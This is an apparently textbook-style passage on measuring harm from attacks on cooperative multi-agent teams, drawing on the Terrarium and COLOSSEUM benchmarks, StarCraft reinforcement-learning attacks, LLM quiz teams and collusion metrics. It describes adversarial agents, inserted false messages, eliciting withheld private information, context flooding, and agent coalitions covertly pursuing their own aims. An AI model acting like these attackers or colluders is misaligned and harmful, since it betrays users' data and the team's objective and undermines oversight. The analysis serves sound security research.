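Terrarium has three tasks of this kind. Ten agents schedule 15 meetings and earn points when attendees like the time and can get there. Eight home assistants decide when to run appliances and try to draw as little power as possible from the main grid. Six personal assistants choose outfits for a party, where users have favourite colours and want to match some friends but not others. In every task, the agents discuss their plans on shared message logs called blackboards before committing to their choices.

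Nakamura and colleagues wanted tasks that allow many kinds of attack, suit language models, and have a quantitative ground truth, meaning a score computed from the task's definition rather than from someone's judgement of the transcript. They argue that a joint goal turns the harm from an attack into "a scalar signal rather than anecdote". Researchers can compare the attacked team with the best possible solution or with an unattacked team. The agents also need private information, because a model that could read all the data could solve the problem alone, leaving no coordination to attack.

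Computational difficulty also influenced the choice. Nakamura and colleagues point out that planning for Dec-POMDPs, the many-step cooperative problems described earlier, is extremely hard, and that finding Nash equilibria in general games is hard too. DCOPs still involve private knowledge and a need to communicate, but many of them have practical solvers. The three tasks come from *CoLLAB*, an earlier benchmark by Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein that used such solvers as a standard for judging language models' solutions.

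### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument that a shared objective makes damage measurable has four premises:

1. The agents' task is to maximise one function, which the researcher knows.
2. The researcher can compute the function's best value, or the score of a comparable team that nobody attacked.
3. The attack caused the shortfall.
4. The shortfall captures the harm.

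Damage can be measured as a number if the objective function is known, there is a baseline to compare against, the attack caused the shortfall from that baseline, and the shortfall captures the harm. The Terrarium paper argues directly for the first two conditions. The third depends on the design of each experiment, and the fourth depends on what the designers put into the score.

### When instructions leave the function unclear

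Agents can't maximise a function that their instructions don't fully describe. Mahmud, Benhamou Goldfajn and Zilberstein (2025) note in *Distributed Multi-Agent Coordination Using Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that agents that infer a DCOP from verbal instructions will often optimise an approximation of it. In an example adapted from theirs, two agents must avoid wearing the same colour. One prefers red to green, and the other prefers the reverse. Each can work out that matching is bad, but they may disagree about whether both wearing red is worse than both wearing green.

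Terrarium's meeting task has a similar gap. According to the prompt, the team earns one point for each attendee who likes the chosen time, plus an unspecified number of points for attendees who can attend. An agent choosing between a time that more attendees like and one that more can attend has to guess how much each is worth.

The researcher's score doesn't depend on how the agents read their instructions. Terrarium starts with the objective function and generates the instructions from it, so the correct score exists before any agent interprets them. Mahmud and colleagues calculated costs from a table they wrote by hand to match the instructions, which is a weaker approach because their ground truth includes their own reading of the text.

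Misreading still lowers the team's score. Mahmud and colleagues tested this kind of team on ten colouring problems, each with ten agents, 23 constraints between pairs and four colours. Nobody attacked the agents. Lower costs are better:

| Team | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Classical algorithm with the true costs | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 117.8 |
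| Random choices | 161.1 |

The gap between the language models and the classical algorithm comes from both poor choices and misreading, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. In another version, each pair of agents first discussed their instructions and tried to agree on a table of costs. GPT-4o's average cost fell slightly, to 97.4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose to 111.5. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that inferring the costs is harder for these models than choosing a good assignment.

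A researcher who subtracts an attacked team's score from the theoretical maximum will count some ordinary misreading of the instructions as damage. Comparing the attacked team with an unattacked team that has the same instructions largely removes this error. An attack may also exploit an ambiguity in the instructions, for example by telling an agent that attendance hardly counts. The comparison still counts the resulting loss as damage, because the unattacked team faces the same ambiguity without the misleading message.

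### Finding the best score

The researcher may know the function but be unable to find its maximum. Exhaustive search over n variables with d possible values each has to check dⁿ assignments. The scheduling example has 2³ = 8 assignments. Terrarium's meeting task has 15 meetings and ten slots, so it has 10¹⁵. Fioretto and colleagues note that finding the best solution to a DCOP is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it for every problem in polynomial time.

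Many problems have a structure that makes the search easier. In the scheduling example, A and C affect each other only through B, so a solver can consider B's options one at a time:

- If B takes slot 1, A and C do best in slot 2 and add 6 points each. With B's 5 points, the total is 17.
- If B takes slot 2, A and C do best in slot 1 and add 8 points each, for a total of 16.

The solver has to compare only two totals. Each additional agent linked only to B would add a small fixed amount of work, whereas in an exhaustive search it would double the number of assignments. DPOP, one of the algorithms that Fioretto and colleagues survey, uses this idea. Its running time grows exponentially with the induced width, roughly the number of variables it must process together, rather than with the total number of variables.

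This advantage disappears when a single function involves every agent. In Terrarium's smart-home task, all eight homes share a limited supply of sustainable power. Whether one home's washing machine draws on the main grid depends on what every other home is running at the time, so a solver like DPOP can't break the problem into small parts.

If a search misses the best assignment, the regret figures will be wrong. Suppose a search of the scheduling example stopped at (1, 2, 1) and reported a maximum of 16. The attack that misled A would then have a regret of 3/16, or about 0.19, instead of 0.24. A team that found the true optimum would have negative regret. The Terrarium paper reports a maximum and minimum for each problem, found "using search", but does not specify whether the search was exhaustive. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura and colleagues take the maximum from a brute-force search or from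 the known design of the task.

Problems with many steps are harder still. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the NEXP-completeness of Dec-POMDP planning, described earlier, holds even for teams of three or more whose combined observations reveal the full state of the world. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) cites an earlier result that even a single decentralised decision is NP-hard for two agents, one with only two actions and the other with three. It also shows that planning becomes easier, though still NP-complete, if the team's combined observations reveal the state and neither agent's actions affect the other's part of the world or what the other observes. These are worst-case results, and a particular small task may be easy.

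Researchers can use a reference run instead of computing the optimum. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura and colleagues define collusion by the drop from the best possible score, but in practice they measure the drop from the team's ordinary solution, which the same procedure produces without collusion. For attacks in general, this means running the team once with the attack and once without it. The comparison requires only one extra run, however many possible assignments there are.

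But a reference run may not be good. Mahmud and colleagues used DSA, a classical algorithm in which each agent repeatedly picks its best value given its neighbours' current values. In the scheduling example, a team that reaches (1, 2, 1) has 16 points. The total drops to 8 if A or C moves alone and to 9 if B does, so no single move improves it. DSA adds occasional random choices to escape such positions, but it isn't guaranteed to find the optimum.

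A team can do better than the reference run it is measured against, as happened in Mahmud and colleagues' meeting problems. DSA had the true costs and averaged 48.1, while a team of GPT-4o-mini agents with only verbal instructions averaged 40.1 (lower is better). Measured against DSA, the language models would have negative regret. A reference run is still useful, but a paper has to state which baseline it used, because regret from the optimum measures how much better the team could have done, and regret from an attack-free run measures the difference the attack made.

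### Separating the attack from ordinary failure

Teams of language models fall short of the maximum even when nobody attacks them. Nakamura and colleagues measured this in Terrarium with three models from OpenAI. In their results, 100 is the best score their search found for a problem and 0 is the worst:

| Model | Meetings | Smart home | Outfits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.1 ± 8.1 | 66.2 ± 22.4 | 58.0 ± 28.0 |
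| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.8 ± 9.0 | 65.4 ± 38.4 | 61.0 ± 15.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 72.8 ± 12.6 | 77.4 ± 38.4 | 58.0 ± 13.0 |

A score of 81.8 corresponds to a normalised regret of about 0.18. If an attacked GPT-4.1-mini team scored 78 on the meeting task, its regret from the maximum would be 0.22, but the attack would have caused only about 0.04 of that. These models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may score closer to the maximum, but regret measured this way would still overstate the attack's damage by whatever gap remained.

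The scores also vary a great deal. If the ± figures are standard deviations, then in the meeting task with GPT-4.1-mini, the difference in mean score between 30 runs with an attack and 30 separate runs without one would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. An attack that lowered the team's score by one or two points could easily go unnoticed.

Matched seeds reduce this uncertainty. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a simulation, so a researcher can generate the same meetings and preferences again. The attacked and unattacked teams then face the same problem, and its difficulty cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The Terrarium experiments used the same 30 seeds for unattacked teams and for teams under attacks meant to lower their scores. UMass Amherst's *Terrarium Framework Documentation* lists 100 seeds for others to use.

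Language models can give different replies to the same prompt, so a matched seed doesn't remove all the randomness. For the main comparison in *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura and colleagues ran each condition twice on each of ten seeds. They gave two agents a private channel and left the task and the agents' instructions unchanged. Any consistent difference from the control runs should therefore come from the channel, but they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate. A control with an extra public channel would help distinguish the two.

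Discarded runs can also distort the comparison. GPT-4.1-nano often failed to make all its choices, and Nakamura and colleagues left such runs out of the averages, which may partly explain why the smallest model has the highest smart-home score. If a researcher used the same filter on attacked teams, the average would exclude the most damaging runs, those in which the attack stopped agents from scheduling anything. Giving incomplete runs the minimum score, or reporting how many there were, would avoid this problem.

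### Why researchers prefer one-step problems

According to the Terrarium documentation, all its DCOP runs have a single iteration, in which the agents plan, act once and receive a score. *COLOSSEUM* gives three requirements that favour this design. The intended objective must be explicit. The researcher must be able to work out, with little computation, what would have happened if some of the agents had acted differently. The regret must reflect what those agents did, not the effects of learning or delayed consequences.

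In the scheduling example, suppose the attacker has moved A and C to slot 1, and the team has scored 9. To measure the damage from A's move, the researcher puts A back in slot 2 and adds up the local functions again. The total is 13, so A's move lowered the score by 4 points, given the other agents' choices. Because the problem has a single step, the researcher doesn't have to run the agents again.

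In a longer task, B might notice that A and C had moved, and switch to slot 2, which would raise the total to 16, one point below the maximum. The attacker's messages would be the same, but the final regret would be 1/17 instead of 8/17 because B had another turn. A researcher who saw only the final score could conclude that the attack was weak, when in fact it was serious and the team recovered.

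This simplicity also limits what the experiments can measure. A real team resists attack partly by recovering from it, and a one-step task leaves no time for recovery. Such a task also omits slow damage, such as a false entry in an agent's memory that causes trouble a week later. Nakamura and colleagues list memory and delayed outcomes among *COLOSSEUM*'s omissions, and suggest that future work could estimate the missing comparisons in longer tasks by simulating or predicting how events would have unfolded.

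### Harms that the score leaves out

An attack can do serious harm without changing the score. Suppose the attacker asks A why it can't take slot 1, instead of telling it that slot 2 is full. A replies that its user has a hospital appointment, and then books slot 2 as planned. The team scores 17 and its regret is 0, but the attacker now knows something private about A's user.

The score also doesn't show who gains and who loses. If A and C cared only about their own convenience, they might steer the team to (1, 2, 1), which lowers the team's score by only one point but takes slot 1 away from B. *COLOSSEUM* includes groups that try to benefit themselves this way while keeping the team's total steady, and some succeed.

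Sometimes the score doesn't match what people would call harm. One task in *COLOSSEUM* simulates hospitals that schedule patients and share supplies. The team earns 1,000 points for each patient who completes treatment, minus one point for every hour since the patient arrived. It loses 300 points each time a department lacks the supplies for a scheduled step. Running out of anaesthetic before a scheduled surgery therefore lowers the score as much as 300 extra hours of delay spread over several patients.

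The team also earns 15 points for every unit of supplies that one hospital sends to another, and loses 10 for every unit left unused at a hospital. If a hospital sends a surplus unit to another that doesn't need it, the team gains 15 points for the transfer, and it loses 10 for the unused unit whether or not it is sent. An attack that caused pointless shipments would therefore raise the score and count as negative damage. The designers presumably wanted to encourage sharing, but a hospital manager might well choose different numbers.

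One reply to these objections is to add the missing harm to the function. The designers could subtract points whenever an agent reveals private information, so that the leak shows up as regret. But they would have to choose the size of the penalty. In the scheduling example, a 2-point penalty would make a leak half as bad as misleading A, and a 20-point penalty would make it worse than losing every meeting. The task doesn't determine which penalty is right, so the regret would partly measure the designers' opinion of privacy.

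The other reply is to treat regret as a measure of damage to the task and to measure other harms separately, as the Terrarium experiments do. To measure leaks, Nakamura and colleagues had a language model compare the information the attacker obtained with the real private information and grade it as fully accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate. For an attack that floods agents with text, they counted the runs that ended in an error. Counting errors needs no judgement, but grading leaks depends on how a model reads the text, which is the kind of evidence the joint score was supposed to replace. A researcher can reduce this dependence by planting a made-up secret, such as a phone number, and searching the messages for it. This works for exact details but would miss a leak that an agent paraphrased.

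## Attacks on cooperative teams

### Errors, attacks and self-interested choices

In the scheduling example, the team scores 17 points when agent A takes slot 2 and 13 when A takes slot 1. A might take slot 1 because it misread its instructions, because an attacker told it that slot 2 was full, or because its own user prefers slot 1, regardless of the effect on the others. The team loses 4 points in each case, so you can't tell the cause from the score.

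In a cooperative setting, all of these are faults, because A's only objective is the team's total. In a mixed-motive game, A may be playing normally when it chooses the slot its user prefers. If A's payoff consists only of its own convenience points, slot 1 is worth 2 to A and slot 2 is worth nothing, so A books slot 1. The team loses the 6 points for the equipment A and B share, although nobody has made a mistake or attacked anyone.

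A team can get a bad result without anyone being at fault. The two rescuers described earlier sometimes enter the wrong door even when they follow the best plan available, because their signals are only 80% reliable.

Teams need separate tests for errors and attacks because testing only with random errors can underestimate the harm from an attacker who chooses which agent to mislead. If a random error puts one of the three agents in the wrong slot, the team loses 4 points when that agent is A or C and 17 when it is B, an average of about 8.3. An attacker who knows the task will mislead B every time, so the team will lose 17 points.

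Outside an experiment, it may be impossible to tell why an agent acted as it did. Terrarium (Nakamura et al.) points out that an agent's actions can look valid while serving many other aims.

### A team against an adversary

If an attacker wants the team to fail, the attacker's payoff is the opposite of the team's. The team members still share one objective, but the game as a whole is no longer cooperative. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals) calls this an adversarial team game and credits the idea to *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997). The team faces a single adversary, and the team members can't coordinate their actions.

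The team's best plan is the one that guarantees the highest average payoff whatever the adversary does. This plan, together with the adversary's best reply, is called a team-maxmin equilibrium. Such an equilibrium always exists and is unique except in degenerate cases, according to *Team-Maxmin Equilibrium*, a study of how to compute it. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence result to a class of games with infinitely many strategies.

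*Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of lecture notes, illustrates the team's difficulty with a version of matching pennies. Two team members and an opponent each secretly show heads or tails. If all three coins match, the team wins 1 from the opponent, and otherwise nobody wins anything.

If the two members toss separate fair coins, both match the opponent a quarter of the time, and no other pair of separate plans guarantees more. But if the members can share a single coin toss that the opponent can't see, they always show the same side as each other and win half the time.

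Unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, the order in which the two sides reveal their plans also matters here. If the opponent announces its odds first, both members can show the likelier side and win at least half the time. If the members announce their separate odds first, they can guarantee only a ¼ chance of winning.

A researcher who wants to know how well a team could have resisted an attack therefore needs to state what its members can share in secret. In this game, a private signal doubles the guarantee, and an attacker who can read the signal removes that advantage. The guarantee may also be hard to compute. Maddila and colleagues cite a proof that finding an exact Nash equilibrium of an adversarial team game is CLS-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any CLS-complete problem.

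### When a member may be the adversary

In an adversarial team game, the team knows who its opponent is. But if an attacker takes over a member, the others may not know which one to distrust. Engineers call it a "Byzantine failure" when a component can fail in any way, including by working against the rest.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) models attacks on a cooperative team by giving each agent a private type, either cooperative or adversarial. Types stay fixed during an episode, and cooperative agents don't learn the other agents' types. An adversary's policy replaces the actions of any adversarial agent, and the team's reward depends on the actions the agents actually take. The model covers errors as well as attacks, since the replacement actions can be random, as after a hardware fault, or as harmful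 as possible.

A small example shows why the agents' beliefs matter. Suppose two robots can lift a crate together for 10 points. If one tries to lift it and the other sabotages the attempt, the team loses 10. A robot can also work alone, which earns the team 2 points whatever its partner does. The partner is faulty with a probability of 10%. A loyal robot could follow any of these policies:

- It could treat every partner as an adversary and always work alone. The team then earns 2.
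- It could act on the 10% figure and always lift. The team earns 10 with a loyal partner and loses 10 with a faulty one, for an average of 8.
- It could watch its partner for long enough to identify it, then lift with a loyal partner and work alone beside a faulty one. Once it knows, the average is 9.2.

Li and colleagues argue that earlier methods for training robust teams resemble the first two policies. Some assume all other agents are adversaries, which makes the team too cautious. Others use a single compromise policy based on the initial odds. In Li and colleagues' method, each agent updates its beliefs from what it observes. They prove that, against a worst-case adversary, the resulting policy eventually does at least as well as one based only on the initial odds.

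The proof relies on the agents' beliefs converging on the truth, which requires loyal and faulty members to behave differently. If a saboteur lifts perfectly until the most valuable crate arrives, its partner has no evidence before then that it is faulty. Agents also have little evidence in a one-step task, because they see each other's messages but no earlier actions.

Li and colleagues also show that the best robust policy may have to be random. An ordinary cooperative problem always has a best plan without randomness, but when one team member may be an adversary, a predictable team can be easier to exploit, as a predictable player is in matching pennies.

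### Attacks on reinforcement learning teams

The early experiments used StarCraft II, a video game in which two armies fight. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked a trained team of five units that shared one reward and fought a computer-controlled force of equal size. They altered one unit's observations so that it chose harmful actions, while the other four kept following their training. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%.

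The attack looks less severe when measured by reward than by win rate. The team lost every battle but kept almost half of its reward, because it still earned points for damaging the enemy.

Lin and colleagues also took direct control of the unit's actions, which allows a comparison between a faulty member and a hostile one. They ran 500 games under each condition:

| Behaviour of one unit | Average reward | Win rate |
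|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Trained to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

Random actions alone produced about 84% of the loss in reward. Most of the loss therefore came from the team's inability to cope with a useless member, and the rest came from hostile actions. The hostile unit first walked away and hid until its team had almost lost, then approached the enemy and was usually killed. A run with only four units would have shown how much of the damage came from the hostile unit's absence.

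Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways to attack such teams. They used two popular training methods, QMIX and MAPPO, with teams of 5 and 11 units. In one test they disturbed the agents' observations. In another they replaced one member with a "traitor" trained to harm the team. They also corrupted the training itself by reversing the sign of the largest 10% of rewards. The win rates were:

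| Team | No attack | Disturbed observations | One traitor | Corrupted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units, QMIX | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 units, MAPPO | 100% | 65.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 units, QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| 11 units, MAPPO | 100% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 32 games. A team that lost all 32 could still have a true win rate of up to about 9%, so small differences near the bottom of the table mean little. The gap between the two training methods under disturbed observations is much too large to be due to chance.

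Corrupted rewards produced an unusual failure. The highest rewards came from damaging and killing enemies, so when the attacker reversed them, the agents learned to flee together instead of fighting. They still cooperated quite competently, but in pursuit of the altered objective.

A traitor can also do harm by influencing its team-mates. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, trained one hostile agent to steer the others into choices that were bad for the whole team. The attacker could influence the other agents only through its own actions, because it had no access to their internal workings and couldn't alter their observations directly. The attacker and the rest of the team have separate reward functions in the paper's model, so the game is formally general-sum, even though the victims form a cooperative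 team.

The researchers compared their attack with four earlier ones in six StarCraft tasks and six simulated robot-control tasks, and it was the most harmful in 10 of the 12. In one StarCraft task, the attacker's teammates reached the enemy at different times and spread their fire over many targets, so the team lost more than one member's contribution.

They also tested the attack on ten small physical robots whose task was to gather in one place. Under the earlier attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under the new attack, the hostile robot lured one other robot away from the rest. Across ten trials, the new attack outperformed each earlier attack by a statistically significant margin. Most of the robots still gathered, however, so the researchers' term for the attack's target, "worst-case cooperation", overstates the physical result.

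In the tests of traitors and disturbed observations, the team's policies were fixed before the attacker started to learn. A fixed team is part of the attacker's environment, so finding the most harmful behaviour is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The results therefore measure how badly a particular unprepared team can fail, rather than what a team could guarantee if it had trained for the attack, which is the value a team-maxmin equilibrium gives.

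Teams with defences have since done better than these unprepared ones. Lin and colleagues had suggested that agents could learn to identify malicious team-mates, or could treat every agent as a potential adversary during training. Li and colleagues developed the first idea into a Bayesian method and criticised the second as too conservative. They report that their agents outperformed earlier defences by large margins in a simple matrix game, a food-gathering game and StarCraft II. The tests included hostile and random team-mates as well as disturbed observations. The method assumes a single attacker who can't switch to another agent during an episode, so it gives no assurance against one who can.

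### Terrarium's results

Attacks on language-model teams have caused much smaller losses in at least one test. Nakamura and colleagues used two attacks to try to lower the scores of GPT-4.1-mini teams in Terrarium's meeting task, which is scored from 0 to 100. In one, a team member turned adversarial and could alter messages on its own blackboard and communicate its own preferences. In the other, an outside attacker inserted false messages into the discussion.

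| Condition | Team score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.8 ± 9.0 | – |
| One adversarial agent | 81.7 ± 9.6 | 0.1 |
| One insertion | 80.8 ± 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Two insertions | 80.6 ± 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Three insertions | 79.1 ± 5.4 | 2.7 |

Nakamura and colleagues write that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the entire system. That claim is hard to reconcile with a loss of 0.1 points, particularly since their main measure of misalignment is the difference in score. They are more cautious when discussing the table, where they call the reductions "not significant" and the impact relatively weak. An adversary could perhaps have changed many meeting times without making the schedule worse, but showing this would require counting the changed meetings.

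The averages may also miss some of the damage, because they leave out incomplete runs.

The contrast with StarCraft has at least two plausible explanations. The hostile StarCraft units learned over many games how to harm one particular team, whereas Terrarium's adversary mainly had to persuade other agents through messages. Also, losing one unit in an evenly matched StarCraft battle makes the team more likely to lose the next. Terrarium's score adds up the results of 15 meetings with at most four attendees each, so scheduling one meeting at a bad time directly affects only a small part of the score.

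Two other attacks succeeded completely, but Nakamura and colleagues didn't report them as losses of joint score. In the first, an agent received private information and an instruction not to reveal it. Another agent then asked for it, and a language model judged the answers 100% accurate. The second overfilled the agents' context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. It caused an error in all 30 runs and used only a fraction of the text needed for the task.

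The context attack, unlike a leak, affects the schedule because a team that stops with an error doesn't book its meetings. If each failed run had received the minimum score of 0, the table would show a loss of 81.8 points instead of a blank entry. How robust Terrarium's teams look therefore depends heavily on how the researcher scores unfinished runs.

### How many runs a small loss requires

The measured losses are small compared with the variation between runs. To work out how many runs would be enough, a researcher needs the standard deviation. Nakamura and colleagues don't define their ± figures, but they are almost certainly standard deviations. One entry for the smart-home task is ±38.4, on a scale from 0 to 100. If this were the standard error of an average over 30 runs, the standard deviation would be 38.4 × √30, or about 210, but scores between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation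 much above 50.

For two independent groups of runs, one with the attack and one without, the usual formula for the size of each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the loss the researcher wants to detect. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of size δ. With σ = 9.0, the formula gives about 174 runs per group for δ = 2.7 and about 127,000 for δ = 0.1.

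Terrarium's 30 matched seeds make the comparison more precise. With a correlation of ρ between the attacked and unattacked scores on the same seeds, the number of matched pairs needed is n × (1 − ρ):

| Loss to detect | Independent runs per group | Pairs if ρ = 0.5 | Pairs if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 174 | 87 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 1,272 | 636 | 127 |
| 0.1 | 127,000 | 64,000 | 13,000 |

Thirty pairs would be enough to detect a loss of 2.7 only if the correlation were at least 0.83. Nakamura and colleagues list the seeds but not the score difference for each, so a reader can't calculate the correlation. If the runs were independent, an experiment with 30 runs in each group would have only about a one in five chance of detecting a real loss of 2.7.

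A loss of 0.1 would hardly matter in practice, so it isn't worth running the 127,000 simulations needed to confirm it. It is more useful to know how large a loss the data can rule out. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the adversarial agent's effect extends from a gain of about 5 points to a loss of about 5. The average damage in completed runs was therefore probably below 5 points, but the experiment doesn't show that one adversarial agent is harmless.

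Nakamura and colleagues also see a clear correlation between the number of insertions and the damage. The four averages fall steadily from no insertions to three, an order that would occur by chance one time in 24 if the insertions had no effect. This is some evidence of a trend, but not enough to estimate its size.

### Teams that answer questions

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research mostly published between 2022 and 2025, describes work on the risks of interaction between agents as still largely exploratory. In many of these experiments, the team discusses a question with a known answer and then votes, and it is judged on whether its answer is correct instead of on a joint score.

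Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, used teams of five agents, two of them malicious. The agents discussed each multiple-choice question for three rounds and then took a majority vote. The malicious agents argued for a wrong answer the attacker had chosen in advance. Luo and colleagues took 400 questions each from tests of general knowledge, common sense and logic, and repeated the experiment with three language models.

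On average, the teams chose the correct answer 35.67% of the time when the malicious agents worked separately and 30.33% when they coordinated. The paper's abstract calls this a relative drop of 5.34%, but it is a drop of 5.34 percentage points, or about 15% in relative terms. Most of the difference comes from GPT-5-Nano, whose accuracy fell by an average of 11.6 points, compared with 3.3 for Qwen-Plus and 1.2 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

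These results don't show how much damage the attacks did in total, because the tables give no accuracy for a team without malicious agents, but the pattern of mistakes provides some evidence. When the malicious agents worked separately, the team chose the attacker's answer 61.42% of the time, which accounts for about 95% of its wrong answers. Ordinary mistakes would probably be spread more widely over the wrong options. In Terrarium, a poor schedule provides no similar evidence of whether an attack caused it.

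A loss in accuracy is an imperfect measure of persuasion, because malicious agents can win a vote without persuading anyone. Suppose each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Five honest agents would reach a correct majority 94% of the time. If two of the five were malicious and always voted for the same wrong answer, the other three would all have to be right to outvote them, which would happen only 51% of the time. Part of any loss in accuracy therefore comes from the malicious votes combined with mistakes the honest agents would have made anyway.

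Luo and colleagues' defence, STAR, addresses both votes and persuasion. A language model checks every sentence in an agent's message and corrects the ones it considers false. Agents with too many suspected falsehoods also lose their vote. Correction alone raised average accuracy across all the experiments from 33.0% to 63.8%, while excluding suspects from the vote alone raised it only to 45.0%. This suggests that false arguments did more damage than malicious votes, although the checker may also have corrected honest agents' mistakes. Running the checker on a team without malicious agents would separate the two effects.

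Luo and colleagues also ran four earlier defences on the same questions. These are the averages of their published results over all models, question sets and attacks:

| Defence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 33.0% |
| Challenger and Inspector (2024) | 45.5% |
| ARGUS (2025) | 48.5% |
| BlindGuard (2025) | 52.0% |
| G-Safeguard (2025) | 57.9% |
| STAR (2026) | 69.8% |

The newer defences did better in this test, but Luo and colleagues designed both STAR and the coordinated attack, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. STAR was also less accurate than G-Safeguard on logic questions with GPT-5-Nano under both kinds of attack, and it roughly doubled the amount of text that the models had to process.

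Multiple-choice quizzes have known answers, so the researcher doesn't have to search for the best possible result, but they leave out much of what a cooperative task is meant to test. Terrarium's agents have to exchange private information to do well, whereas each agent in a quiz has the whole question and could answer it alone. The natural comparison for an attacked team on a quiz is therefore a single unattacked model. If that model does better, the simplest defence is to stop using a team.

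The all-or-nothing score also misses partial damage. If an attack convinces one of five agents but the other four outvote it, the score is the same as if the attack had convinced none. A joint score such as Terrarium's can reflect a single badly chosen meeting, though detecting such a small change takes many more runs.

STAR acts on any false sentence, so it treats errors and attacks in the same way. This is reasonable when every agent should be trying to find the correct answer, but an honest agent that makes too many mistakes can also lose its vote. Luo and colleagues report that STAR identified more than 70% of malicious agents with every model and question set. That figure doesn't include the honest agents it wrongly excluded.

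## Collusion inside a cooperative task

The malicious agents in the quiz experiments tried to make their team fail. Some agents can also harm a team by working together for their own benefit, which is harder to notice because the team may still do most of its job. *COLOSSEUM*, the auditing framework mentioned earlier, studies this kind of collusion. Nakamura and colleagues start with a DCOP and look for signs that some of the agents are jointly pursuing a different aim.

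### How a hidden aim changes the game

Nakamura and colleagues write F_n for the team's intended objective and F_c for the objective of the colluding group, which they call the coalition. The coalition acts as though it were maximising a mixture of the two:

F_λ(x) = (1 − λ)F_n(x) + λF_c(x)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the coalition is loyal to the team, and at 1 it cares only about its own objective. The outcome x is Δ-collusive if the coalition's behaviour leaves the joint objective at least Δ below its best value, F_n(x*):

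F_n(x*) − F_n(x) ≥ Δ

The team's score must be divided among the agents before a coalition can favour its own members. Each agent's share is its credited reward, rᵢ, and the credited rewards of all the agents add up to F_n. By default, F_c is the sum of the coalition members' credited rewards.

In the scheduling example, suppose each pair of agents splits its 6 points equally, and each agent keeps its own points for slot 1. If A and C form a coalition, two assignments matter:

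| Assignment (A, B, C) | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C | Team total | A and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 11 | 3 | 17 | 6 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 10 |

The second assignment gives A and C 4 more points between them than the first, but the team scores 1 point less. The mixture equals 17 − 11λ under the first assignment and 16 − 6λ under the second, so the coalition prefers the second when λ is above 0.2. Even a coalition that gave three-quarters of the weight to the team's objective (λ = 0.25) would switch.

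The game is now mixed-motive. B is still loyal and prefers (2, 1, 2), while A and C prefer (1, 2, 1). Both sides want to avoid having all three agents book the same slot, which would give the team 9 points in slot 1 and none in slot 2. If A and C announce that they are taking slot 1 and B believes them, B should move to slot 2, because staying would reduce the team's total to 9. B's loyalty therefore lowers its own credit from 11 to 6.

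The conflict here comes entirely from the hidden aim. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) instead offers secret channels to agents in competitive and mixed-motive games, where their interests differ from the start.

### Measuring who gains

To find out who gained from an outcome, Nakamura and colleagues calculate a regret for each agent. Agent i's regret is the extra credit it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same:

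δᵢ(x) = max r_i(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) − r_i(x)

The maximum is over agent i's possible choices xᵢ′, and x₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actual choices. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members. A positive value means the outsiders could, on average, have improved their own credit more than the members could have by choosing differently.

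This measure misses the shift in the scheduling example. At (1, 2, 1), A or C would drop from 5 points to 0 by moving alone, and B would drop from 6 to 5. At (2, 1, 2), A or C would drop from 3 to 2, and B from 11 to 0. Every agent's regret is therefore zero at both assignments, and so is coalition advantage. Subtracting the reference run's coalition advantage doesn't help, because that advantage is also zero.

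To see the shift, a researcher has to compare the credited rewards with those in the reference run. A and C have each gained 2 points, and B has lost 5. Regret doesn't measure these changes because it takes the other agents' choices as given, and B made the best choice left after A and C had taken slot 1.

Coalition advantage can also be positive when the coalition gains nothing. Suppose A and B are the coalition instead, and they persuade C to take slot 1. The assignment is then (2, 1, 1), with credits of 3, 8 and 2. C could have earned 3 in slot 2, so its regret is 1, while A and B have no regret. Coalition advantage is therefore 1, although the coalition's credit has fallen from 14 to 11 and C has lost only 1 point.

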